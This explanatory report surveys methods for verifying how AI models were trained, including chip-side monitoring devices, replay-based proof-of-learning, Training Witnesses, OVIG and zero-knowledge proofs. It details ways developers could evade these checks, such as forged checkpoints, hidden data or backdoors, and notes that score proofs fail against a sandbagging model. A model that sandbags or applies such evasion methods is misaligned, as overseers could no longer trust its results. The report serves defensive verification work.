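Engineers could put a simpler device next to AI chips instead of trying to make the chips themselves trustworthy. The device would only hash data and keep a log, so it would not need the most advanced circuits. An older type of factory could make it while representatives of both sides watched, and an examiner could check its circuits afterwards if they were simple and large enough. Harack and colleagues say that examiners can already reliably image older chips with a single layer of circuits.

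One design, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip inside a protective enclosure. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, much as Shavit proposed, or control which other chips it communicates with. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys or destroys the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. This would address the greatest weakness of Shavit's plan, that so many chips are already in use.

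Adding new functions to the AI chips themselves would take longer. It would probably require the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, which guard their designs closely and whose governments regard those designs as a matter of national security. Harack and colleagues think it would then take several years for the new chips to make up a meaningful share of those in use. A rival state would also want proof that the new circuits had no other purpose, and nobody knows how to prove that for such a complex chip.

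The same team thinks engineers might design, build and install separate devices in as little as several months. That looks optimistic. The team itself says many questions remain about the cost and time needed to install one such system, which records network traffic, on a large scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says most of the methods it surveys still need years of work, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between today's commercial attestation and hardware that could resist a hostile state.

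A separate device also needs access to enough data to be useful. If it reads a snapshot of the weights through the AI chip, a compromised chip could supply false ones. Recording the data that passes between chips is more reliable, because thousands of chips cannot train a large model together without constantly exchanging data.

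## Replaying parts of a training run

The fingerprints in Shavit's chip scheme are useful only if a verifier can tell a genuine training transcript from an invented one. His 2023 paper defined that problem but did not solve it. Because repeating a whole run is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to repeat a small part and judge the rest from it.

### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed an early scheme of this kind for two situations. In one, two companies each claim to have trained the same model, and a court has to decide between them. In the other, someone splits a training job among strangers' computers and wants to know whether each computer did its share.

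The developer trains as usual but also records the starting weights, the settings, the data in each batch and a series of checkpoints. It should publish a commitment to these records before the verifier chooses which ones to check. The verifier picks an interval between two checkpoints, loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the later checkpoint. It accepts the interval if the two are close enough.

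If Meta had kept a checkpoint every 2,000 updates while training its largest Llama 3 model, it would have stored 600 checkpoints, or about 490 terabytes of weights. Replaying the training between two consecutive checkpoints on the same cluster would take about 2.7 hours and cost $100,000 to $200,000, based on cost estimates for the whole run. That is expensive for one spot check, but a government could afford a few dozen.

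Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record by reversing the training steps from the finished weights would take at least as much computation as training. Someone who had stolen a model would therefore gain nothing by inventing a history for it. But this argument applies only to a cheat who wants to save computation, and a developer hiding a dataset from a regulator may be willing to use more.

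Other researchers have since published several ways to make false records pass the original test, so a verifier should not rely on it alone.

### Testing for memorised data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pursued a harder goal, which was to establish exactly which data produced a model, even if the developer had plenty of computing power to use for deception. They kept the replay test, which divides the distance between the two results by the average distance the weights moved during the interval. If the weights moved 10 units and the results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. They also added two defences.

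One safeguard prevents the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient order for the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a short number that it chooses, and hashes the result to get a seed. Publicly known programs turn that seed into the starting weights and the data order. If the developer later changes one character in one document, it gets a different seed and a completely different order, which will not match the checkpoints. An honest developer can change the short number to run several experiments on the same data.

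The other defence is a cheap test that a verifier can apply to every checkpoint. Language models briefly memorise what they have just seen. The verifier can measure this using the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts a text:

memorisation of a passage = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on the passage.

In an honest transcript, this figure is highest, on average, at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on that part of the data, and then it fades. When Choi and colleagues made false checkpoints by blending two real ones, they could keep the ordinary loss smooth, but the peaks of memorisation were missing.

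The verifier needs only about 1% of the passages in each interval. Measuring the loss on a passage takes about a third of the computation of training on it, and the protocol requires about four such sets of measurements, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. Replaying any intervals that look suspicious takes additional computation.

The same measurements can expose a developer that skipped some of the data it claims to have used. The verifier looks at how much each passage's memorisation rose during the interval and finds the level below which 10% of the unseen passages fall. Any declared training passages that the developer skipped should behave like unseen text, so about 10% of them should also fall below that level. If only 2% of all the declared passages do, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of them (2% divided by 10%).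 The real figure may well be lower, and the verifier can replay the interval to find out.

For their main tests, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an old language model, on 8.8 billion tokens. They also found the effect in published models of up to a billion weights. It was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the updates are smaller.

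Undeclared additions to the training data are the main gap, because a verifier cannot measure how well a model remembers a document the verifier doesn't know about. A large addition still moves the weights further than usual. Adding 50% more data of the same kind to one interval produced a visible jump, as did adding 5% more from a different source (computer code). Smaller additions confined to a few intervals would go unnoticed, and Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet find an inserted backdoor or a copyright violation. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on data that does not exist when such a run begins.

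### Why honest replays differ

Every test that accepts a near match leaves a dishonest developer some room to cheat. How loose the test must be depends on why honest replays differ.

The results differ because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813 (shortened here) and 0.2. In the standard 32-bit format, adding them in that order gives 23.3828144, while adding 0.2 before 13.162813 gives 23.3828125.

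The two sums differ by about 0.000002, and rounding them to a common 16-bit format makes the difference about 8,000 times larger. The nearest values available in that format are 23.375 and 23.390625, and the second sum lies exactly halfway between them. The chip rounds the first sum up and the second down, so the results are 0.015625 apart.

The order of addition depends on the hardware. A GPU divides a large sum among thousands of small calculations running at once, and different types of GPU divide the sum differently because they have different numbers of processing units and different amounts of fast memory. When Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version, the random seed and the relevant settings, they could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but the same run on another type produced a different model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds that a new version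 of the training software can also change the result.

A verifier could avoid the problem by buying the same chips as the developer and keeping the same software. That may be practical for a regulator that oversees a few large companies, but it rules out many other possible verifiers.

### Sharing the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get exactly the same weights on different GPUs. The developer calculates in a 64-bit format and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs at first affect only the last few digits, and rounding nearly always removes them.

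The exceptions are results close to the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers, where one GPU may round up and the other down. The developer therefore logs how it rounded these results, and the verifier rounds them the same way. The developer marks all other results in the log for normal rounding.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this method on the full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and on further training of a 117-million-weight GPT-2. The developer and verifier got identical weights whichever of three types of Nvidia GPU each used. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

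The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the model at every step. The verifier had to correct its own rounding only about 20 times per step, but the developer could not predict where those corrections would be needed, so it logged millions of rounding decisions, nearly all of them unnecessary.

Exact agreement makes it much easier to settle a dispute. Suppose a verifier repeats a run of 1.2 million steps, and both sides hash their weights into a Merkle tree after every step. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the tree, halving the range of steps each time. After about 21 comparisons they know the first step on which they disagree, and a judge needs to repeat only that step. The verifier still has to repeat the whole run for this procedure, but it could also use exact matching for a spot check.

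A dishonest developer could write false rounding decisions into the log. This would let it choose among the slightly different models that honest training on the declared data might have produced, but not add a backdoor of its choice. Srivastava and colleagues think the risk is small but say it needs more study. They also had not adapted the method to training spread over many chips, which every large model requires.

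Later projects try to avoid needing the log. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs bit for bit on ordinary processors, if the verifier knows which GPU the developer used. It succeeded in every test on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run whose developers chose only operations that give the same bits on any hardware. They also made the order of the data independent of the cluster's size, so an auditor can replay a training step on a single device. However, a single non-reproducible operation prevents a verifier with different hardware from reproducing the run.

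### Training Witnesses: a record of every step

Checkpoints are so large that developers save them rarely, and a verifier who wants to check one step may have to replay thousands. Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses system instead writes a small record of every step. A program running beside the training software picks random steps and replays them immediately, while everything it needs is still in memory. The replay should match exactly because it runs on the developer's own chips, the same hardware used for the training. The developer publishes the record, and a verifier can check it without doing any training.

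For each step, the program first records fingerprints of the weights, the update rule's running averages, and the batch of data. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and averages. It then draws a random number to decide whether to replay the step. The draw depends on a hash of these fingerprints and on a secret that changes after every use, so the developer has to commit to a step before it can know whether the program will check it. In the tests, the program replayed 1% of steps.

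Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once. Anyone who later changed, removed or inserted an entry would break the chain. The state at the end of one step must match the state at the start of the next.

A developer might try to hide training data inside the training code, where the batch fingerprints would not cover it. The system therefore compiles the training step into a self-contained program, measures its size, and uses that program for the replays.

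#### A cheap fingerprint of the weights

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program first condenses them. It multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower matrix of random numbers (whose columns are perpendicular and have length one), then hashes the result. Liu and Sharma call this a projection.

Suppose a row of the matrix has 1,000 weights and the projection reduces it to 10 numbers. Each number is a sum of all 1,000 weights, each multiplied by its own random factor, and every sum uses different factors. If somebody changes one weight, all 10 sums change. To hide the change, a cheat would have to alter other weights so that the effects cancel in all 10 sums at once. With random factors, this is practically impossible unless at least 11 weights change.

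#### Where an undeclared change would show up

A developer could train on an undeclared document between two recorded steps. But training changes nearly all the weights, so the projection at the start of the next step would no longer match the one at the end of the previous step.

The developer could also alter the weights within a step, by declaring one batch and training on another. The chain would look continuous, because the next step starts from the altered weights. But if the program replays the falsified step with the declared batch, it will get different weights and running averages. By the spot-check formula, a developer that falsifies 100 steps has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that falsifies 300 has a 95% chance.

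A more careful cheat could edit the weights directly in a way that leaves the projection the same. Each replay therefore also compares one weight chosen at random, which is more likely to catch a change that has to alter more weights. This gives very little protection against the smallest possible change. In a model with a billion weights, the chance of catching a change to 11 of them in one step is 1% × 11 in a billion, or about one in nine billion.

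A change this restricted may not be able to do anything useful for an attacker, which is what protects the model in practice. Liu and Sharma tested this on a model with 100 million weights. They gave an optimisation program the full details of the projection and used it to try to change the model's answers to certain texts without changing its other answers or its fingerprint. In every result they report, the fingerprint revealed the change. This is encouraging, but they tried only one kind of attack, on a small model, and they had designed the defence themselves.

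#### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma trained models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. Training the 2.02-billion-weight model on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long with their system as without it, and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Most of the delay comes from copying the running averages out of the GPU's memory and writing the record. The replays account for little of the overhead.

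If the same overhead applied to Meta's Llama 3 run, uninterrupted training would take 80 days instead of 67, and the cost would rise by between $11 million and $23 million. Nobody has tried the system on thousands of chips, where the overhead could be higher or lower.

The researchers tested detection by replacing, adding or removing training sequences. When they made these changes at rates that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the system detected them almost every time. The memorisation test from Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect the additions.

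However, Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run. If a verifier replays 1% of steps, a developer that puts 500 undeclared documents in 500 different steps has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. If the documents all fit into one step, that chance rises to 99%, and it is still 90% if the verifier replays 10% of steps. The effect of that one step may fade as training continues, but a verifier should not count on it.

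#### Asking whether a text was in the training data

The record also lets a verifier check whether the developer used a particular text. Besides hashing each batch, the program records a short hash of the fixed-length sequence starting at each token. The verifier hashes the text in question and looks for a match.

A match shows that the text was in a declared batch. Finding no match is more useful here than with an ordinary list of training data, because the chain and the replays give some assurance that the list is complete. This could help show, for example, that a developer did not train its model on a test's questions. If the developer releases only the weights, the verifier can still check that the test questions were absent, but it cannot confirm the whole training dataset.

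These searches find only exact copies. A translation or paraphrase of a test question would have different hashes, although the model might learn just as much from it.

#### What the verifier has to trust

The verifier sees only a signed statement that a replay took place, so the verification depends entirely on the program that signs it. That program runs on a machine whose memory, storage and training code the developer controls.

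Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes that a strong cryptographic method protects this program. That method would slow training down, so the practical version hides the signing secrets inside software that has been deliberately scrambled to make it hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate this software. If that is wrong, the developer could sign a record of a run that never happened, and the chain and the arithmetic would still look correct.

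No professional has done a full security audit. The researchers instead gave the software to an AI agent running on the model Kimi K3 and told it to produce a false record that would pass. The agent tried for eight hours and failed, which is weak evidence about what a company or government could do in several months.

The system does not need much more security for its current use. Liu and Sharma built it mainly for scientific papers and run a public leaderboard where researchers can submit their records. A researcher who wants to exaggerate a result is unlikely to spend months taking apart scrambled software. A verifier facing a more determined opponent could ask that the signing program run in secure hardware, but would then have to trust the hardware.

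### OVIG: replaying on the verifier's hardware

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has outsiders do the replay, so the verifier does not have to trust software on the developer's machine. The system is for customers who pay another company to train an existing model further on the customers' data.

The training company saves a checkpoint at the end of every interval, for example every 2,000 steps, and records a commitment to all of them on a blockchain. A random draw then selects some of the intervals, and each member of a committee replays them on its own GPU.

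The committee's GPUs may differ from the company's, so the test has to allow for differences in rounding. It compares gradients rather than the weights themselves. A gradient is the list of small changes, one for each weight, that would most quickly reduce the error on a batch of data. Each member calculates one gradient from the company's weights at the end of the interval and another from its own weights, using the same batch, and measures how far apart the two gradients are.

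To decide how much difference is acceptable, the organisers first run honest training on a range of GPUs. They sort the differences by size and record several percentiles, such as the median and the 90th, because a single average could hide a large change to a few weights. They triple these values to get the limits, and the company's result has to stay within all of them.

Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on ten types of GPU. Even before they tripled the limits, at most 0.43% of honest steps failed the test. With the tripled limits, the worst result was 1.1%, when they calibrated on one dataset and tested on another.

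The test caught every example of several common shortcuts, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and training at lower precision than agreed. Su and colleagues also simulated a company that secretly pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, as hard as it can without failing the test. They compared their limits with a proof-of-learning test that uses the distance between weights. The table shows the share of targeted answers the company changed in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, and ResNet-152, an image classifier.

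| Steps in each interval | Distance between weights, Qwen3-4B | Distance between weights, ResNet-152 | OVIG, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Longer intervals save storage, but honest results drift further apart, so a test based on distance has to be more lenient. The memorisation test also did badly, letting the attacker change 86% of the chosen answers in Qwen3-4B. Su and colleagues set up the rival tests themselves and did not reproduce the full systems, so those tests might do better in an independent comparison.

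When the system replayed 5% of the 2,000-step intervals, it added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. The checkpoints for a million steps took up 46 gibibytes, but the company was training only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. Checkpoints of all the weights would take up about 160 times as much space, or more than 7 tebibytes.

The zeros in the table apply only to intervals that the committee replays. A million-step run has 500 intervals, of which the committee replays 25, so a company that cheats in one interval has a 95% chance that it won't be replayed. To compensate, Su and colleagues have the company pay a deposit in advance, which it loses along with its fee if any replayed interval fails.

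If the chance of catching a cheat is 5% and the chance of wrongly punishing an honest company is 0.5%, the fee and deposit together must be at least 1/(0.05 − 0.005), or about 22, times what the company could gain by cheating. In the paper's example, a deposit of $493 is enough. If the committee replayed only 1% of the intervals, the deposit would have to be $2,436.

This is reasonable for a company tempted to save on electricity. It would not deter someone who wanted to put a backdoor into a hospital's model and was willing to lose the deposit. The customer could ask for a larger deposit, but would have to guess how much the backdoor was worth to the attacker. The system also needs most of the committee to be honest.

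### What a perfect replay leaves open

If a verifier could replay every step of a training run and check that every result matched exactly, it would notice if the developer had left out a stage of reinforcement learning, because the recorded steps would not produce the released weights. That would fill one of the gaps in the EU's documentation. The verifier could also add up the computing power used in those steps instead of accepting the developer's total.

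The verifier would still have to decide whether the declared training was acceptable. If a developer lists a poisoned document among its training data, the replay will still match. Someone has to search the data for such documents, and Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. In the subliminal learning experiments, a replay would confirm that the student model was trained on the lists of numbers, but not which teacher model generated them.

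Reinforcement learning adds a similar difficulty. A verifier can replay an update to check that it follows from the recorded answers and rewards. To check that the model gave those answers and that the reward program assigned those rewards, the verifier would also have to replay the generation and scoring of the answers.

The record also has to start from some set of weights. The verifier can examine these weights, but Liu and Sharma make no claim about what they already contain. A developer could do the forbidden training first, then start its record from the resulting model and describe that model as an existing one. Generating the starting weights from a seed prevents this only for a run that starts from scratch. If the run starts from another company's model, the verifier needs that company's records too.

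A flawless transcript of one run also reveals nothing about undeclared runs, which is why Shavit wanted snapshots from every chip.

Replays by an outsider also raise a confidentiality problem, because the outsider needs the training data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes at first, and supply the data and weights inside a secure computing cluster when the verifier needs them. A company might accept this arrangement with its own regulator, but a state is much less likely to accept verification by a rival unless it can prove that it followed the rules without showing the data.

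## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer do the work itself and convince the verifier that the result is right, without revealing the data, weights or code. Some cryptocurrencies already use such proofs to show that a hidden payment followed the rules. Nobody has yet produced one for the full training run of a large language model.

### Proving a sum without showing its parts

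Suppose a developer trained a model in two stages, using 3 × 10²⁴ operations in the first and 5 × 10²⁴ in the second. The developer wants to prove that the total is 8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, without revealing how much each stage used.

The developer first hides the 3 and the 5 in commitments that allow arithmetic. It picks a secret random number for each stage, say 4 and 2. It then calculates the following, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23:

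2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves 4

2⁵ × 3² = 288, which leaves 12.

The prover publishes the commitments 4 and 12. Later it announces the sum of its two hidden values, 8, and the sum of its two random numbers, 6. The verifier multiplies the commitments to get 48, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. It then calculates 2⁸ × 3⁶ = 186,624, which also leaves 2. The remainders match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents.

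The verifier now knows the total but not how it splits between the stages, because stages of 0 and 8, with random numbers 3 and 3, would also have produced 4, 12 and 6. With a divisor as small as 23, a cheat could use trial and error to find a false total that passes, so real schemes use far larger numbers.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the properties that a protocol like this needs:

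- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the developer follows the protocol, an honest verifier accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of getting it accepted.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

Cryptographers establish zero knowledge by showing that the verifier could have written the whole exchange alone, so the exchange cannot have revealed the developer's secret. In the example, the verifier could choose 4 and 6 at random and work out that the other published number must be 12 for a total of 8.

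Practical zero-knowledge proofs are also usually short and quick to check. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call any short proof "zero-knowledge", even if it hides nothing.

The proof in the example shows only that the two figures add up. A developer that committed to 3 when the first stage took 30 would pass, so a useful proof of training has to cover the training itself.

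### Why training is hard to prove

Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and a verifier can quickly check a matrix product. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two will almost never match. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. Proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, in which random challenges reduce a claim about a large sum to a claim about a single value.

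These shortcuts need exact arithmetic. GPUs round, and the two ways of calculating round at different points, so even a correct C would fail the test. Existing systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers and proving the calculation for that version. The conversion can slightly change the results, which may not matter for a single answer from a model. In training, however, the proof would cover a slightly different run from the one that took place, and the differences could grow with every update.

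Training also requires proving much more than inference (a model answering a prompt) does. A proof of inference covers one pass through the model with fixed weights. A training step adds calculating and applying a change to each weight. Each step must start from exactly the weights that the last one produced, and Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 1.2 million steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

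An early system, *zkDL* (2023), proved each training step for a small network in under a second. The table compares it with later systems, using figures collected by Liang and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues. The tests used different hardware and methods, so the times show only the rough scale.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million | Under 1 second |
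| Kaizen | One training step of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| zkLLM | One pass through 2,048 tokens, without training | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |

VeriLoRA handles much larger models than Kaizen partly because it covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which changes far fewer weights. Proving a step still takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At Kaizen's speed, proving 1.2 million steps would take more than 33 years for a network 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3. Checking the finished proof is fast, at 130 milliseconds for Kaizen, so the developer does nearly all the computation.

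Proofs of inference may be improving faster. Xia and colleagues list a company's claim that it proved the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on one GPU, but the only source is the company's blog post.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways for states to check each other's AI projects. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it puts the overhead of proving training at roughly 500,000 times the cost of the training. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

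Proofs of training also tend to reveal the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes them as showing that a developer trained a model with a public algorithm, while the data can stay private. Companies often guard their methods and model designs as closely as their data.

### The June 2026 proposal

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the high estimates come from trying to prove everything. They propose spot-checking selected work with a zero-knowledge proof instead of having an outsider repeat it. Their design covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

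Before the run, the developer writes a precise description of one training step, including the model's layers, the number formats, the order of additions and the rule for choosing each batch of data. It publishes a commitment to this description, the dataset and the initial weights. The description stays secret, except that an auditor could infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

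A commitment made at this point is only a statement of intent, so the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the description.

During the run, the chips fingerprint six intermediate results in every layer at every step. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 126 layers, this makes 756 fingerprints per step, covering about 35 gigabytes of numbers. The developer publishes them in a chain, like the entries in Training Witnesses. Network taps also fingerprint the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, a developer could publish consistent fingerprints for a computation that never took place.

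The auditor then signs the end of the chain, which freezes the record, and only afterwards reveals which steps it will check. A random seed determines these steps. The auditor picked and committed to the seed before training began, so it cannot change the selection after seeing the record.

For each selected step, the developer loads the stored weights and repeats the calculation on its own GPUs. The results must match the original numbers exactly, so the whole run must use deterministic training. A separate proof program takes the recomputed values as private inputs and checks that they match the published fingerprints and that the arithmetic connecting them is correct. The auditor receives only the proof, which would be about 200 kilobytes.

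#### Proving the rounding

The proof program checks the rounded arithmetic that the GPU performed. If a machine that stores four digits rounds a sum of 1,000.4 to 1,000, the program can verify that the exact sum is 1,000.4 and, separately, that 1,000 is the nearest number the machine can store. Both checks use only whole-number arithmetic once the program has split each number into its sign, its digits and the position of its decimal or binary point.

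This is slower than the matrix shortcut, because the program must add the terms of each sum in the order the GPU used. The auditor therefore samples again within each step, choosing 4,605 entries from each large matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. Sampling cuts the work of proving a step by roughly a factor of 100,000.

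### What it would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Meta's. Most of this comes from deterministic training, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in their tests of a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. They estimate that fingerprinting would add 0.5–1.5%, assuming better software than they have now.

Generating the proofs takes extra compute. The paper's example, a mix of checks for a 100,000-step training run, uses 1,024 GPUs to generate them.

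| What the developer proves | Time per proof | Cost per proof | Number of proofs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is about $326,000, or a third of 1% of the training budget. But this mix gives much less assurance than checking 1,000 steps, as the paper's main security calculation assumes. If 1% of the steps are false, 1,000 checks have about a one in 23,000 chance of missing them all. At $14,000 for each full step, those checks would cost $14 million. The ten full-step proofs in the cheaper mix would miss every false step about 90% of the time. The thousands of smaller checks would help, but each tests only a small part of a step.

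Like any spot check, this is unlikely to catch a single false step, which 1,000 checks would have a 1% chance of selecting. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as suitable for detecting cheating but not for ruling it out.

Storage also limits which steps the auditor can choose. One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes. A large data centre can easily spare that, but at the pace of Meta's run, 100 steps cover only about eight minutes. The developer would have to reconstruct older steps from saved checkpoints, or the auditor would have to make a new random selection from each window of 100 steps before the developer deletes it. The 81 terabytes also exclude the update rule's running averages, which usually need more space than the weights.

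### What nobody has built yet

No one has built the complete design, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state in their paper's title that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training "is possible". They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 if work began when the paper appeared. They compare this with six to ten years for special verification chips.

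They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward half of a training step in the GPU's own rounded arithmetic. This half computes how to change each weight. Nobody has proved it this way even for a language model with a million weights, and they say failure would mean redesigning the protocol. VeriLoRA proves backward steps only for a version of the model converted to exact arithmetic.

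Hardware errors are another difficulty. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. An honest developer could therefore fail a check, and a dishonest one could try to blame deliberate changes on hardware faults. Auditors don't yet have a way to tell the two apart.

The basic design also omits several things that large developers do:

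- **Mixture-of-experts models**, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. The model decides the route as it runs, so the developer would have to commit to every routing decision too.
- **Reinforcement learning**, for which the developer would have to record the random seeds so that it could reproduce the model's answers, and prove how it calculated the rewards.
- **Training across several data centres**, where different organisations may control parts of the network.
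- **Traffic inside a node**, meaning the data that chips in the same machine exchange, which the network taps cannot see.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these as additions that would not require a new design, but the additions are substantial. They say mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important to the most capable systems. A proof limited to dense pre-training would already leave out models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

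### Proving that a run stayed below a threshold

A computing-power threshold suits this design better than most rules, because extra computation is hard to hide in a small part of the record. The developer would commit in advance to a maximum number of operations. Each proof would include a running total of operations, calculated from the committed description of a step, and would fail if the total exceeded the maximum.

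Meta's run averaged about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per step. If Meta had promised to stay below 10²⁵ operations, it would have reached that limit after about 316,000 of its 1.2 million steps and could not have produced a valid proof for any later step.

A developer could try to understate the work in each step by declaring a smaller model. If the real model had wider layers, its weight matrices would be larger and its fingerprints would not fit the declared dimensions. If it had more layers, its results would not follow from the declared layers. If the developer ran extra steps instead, the network taps would count more exchanges between machines than the record contained.

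It could also train on more data than it declared. If it used α times the declared amount, only 1/α of the steps would use declared data, and *Q* random checks would expose the rest with probability

1 − α^(−*Q*).

If Meta had declared only 3.7 trillion of its 15.6 trillion tokens, to bring its reported total down to 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, α would be about 4.2, and four checks would have a better than 99% chance of finding undeclared data. Finding an extra 10% of data with the same confidence would take 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs for checking a threshold would cost only $15,000 to $25,000, although the developer would still have to pay for deterministic training and fingerprinting.

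This would greatly improve on the figure developers now report to the AI Office. The regulator could check it without learning how the model was built, and a developer that declared only half its true total would run a high risk of being caught.

Like replays, the basic design has a serious gap at the beginning of the run. It does not prove that the initial weights are fresh random numbers, so a developer could train a model elsewhere first, then start the counter at zero with the trained weights. Shavit's seeded starting weights would help in principle. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a planned upgrade to establish where the initial weights came from, but have not worked out the details.

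Undeclared chips also remain a gap. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared uses of computing power from showing that there are no undeclared uses, and point out that a cheat will target whichever check is weakest.

### Proving a score instead

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by instead proving how the finished model scores on a test. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor first decides how to score the model and what range of scores is acceptable. The auditor reveals the test material only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then runs the model on this material and proves the resulting score without showing the weights.

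The developer must commit to the model before seeing the auditor's questions, because otherwise it could train the model on them. The auditor needs new questions for each audit, since the developer sees the questions during the test.

The time needed to generate a proof does not depend on how long training took. For a test of 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A thousand such tests of the 13-billion-weight model would take about 36 hours on one GPU, which a developer could easily afford. The auditor can check each proof in under half a second.

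However, Liang and colleagues calculated these times instead of measuring complete proofs of real models. They timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers, estimating some times from measurements at other sizes, and added up the results. Their system also proves the score of a copy whose weights have been converted to whole numbers, so an auditor would want evidence that the copy behaves like the model the public uses.

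A proof of this kind does very little to show whether a model crossed a computing-power threshold, because a model that reaches a given score may have used 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁶, depending on the quality of its data and methods. Liang and colleagues say that their certificates do not establish where a model came from or whether it is safe in general.

The proof is more useful for a rule about what a model can do. A regulator could require a minimum score on a test of refusing dangerous requests, and the proof would prevent the developer from claiming a score the committed model did not achieve. An upper limit on scores in a test of dangerous abilities would be less reassuring, because the proof would be valid even if the model was sandbagging.

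### When the answer depends on somebody's judgement

Some checks need information that no calculation can supply, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory result. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general method can make such checks zero-knowledge, even if the verifier is allowed to spend much longer on them than the original work took.

One example is a company that says its secret molecule passed a toxicity test. The company could invent a passing result and build its proof around it, and its messages to a partner would look the same as an honest company's. To tell the difference, the partner would have to ask the laboratory about that molecule, and so would learn what it is. The mathematical result uses an idealised source that gives random answers, so zero-knowledge proofs may still be possible for some particular tests.

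Chiesa and colleagues also show that having the source sign each answer solves the problem. The company can then prove that it holds a laboratory-signed result for its molecule without revealing the molecule or the result. The partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only real results and to protect its signing key.

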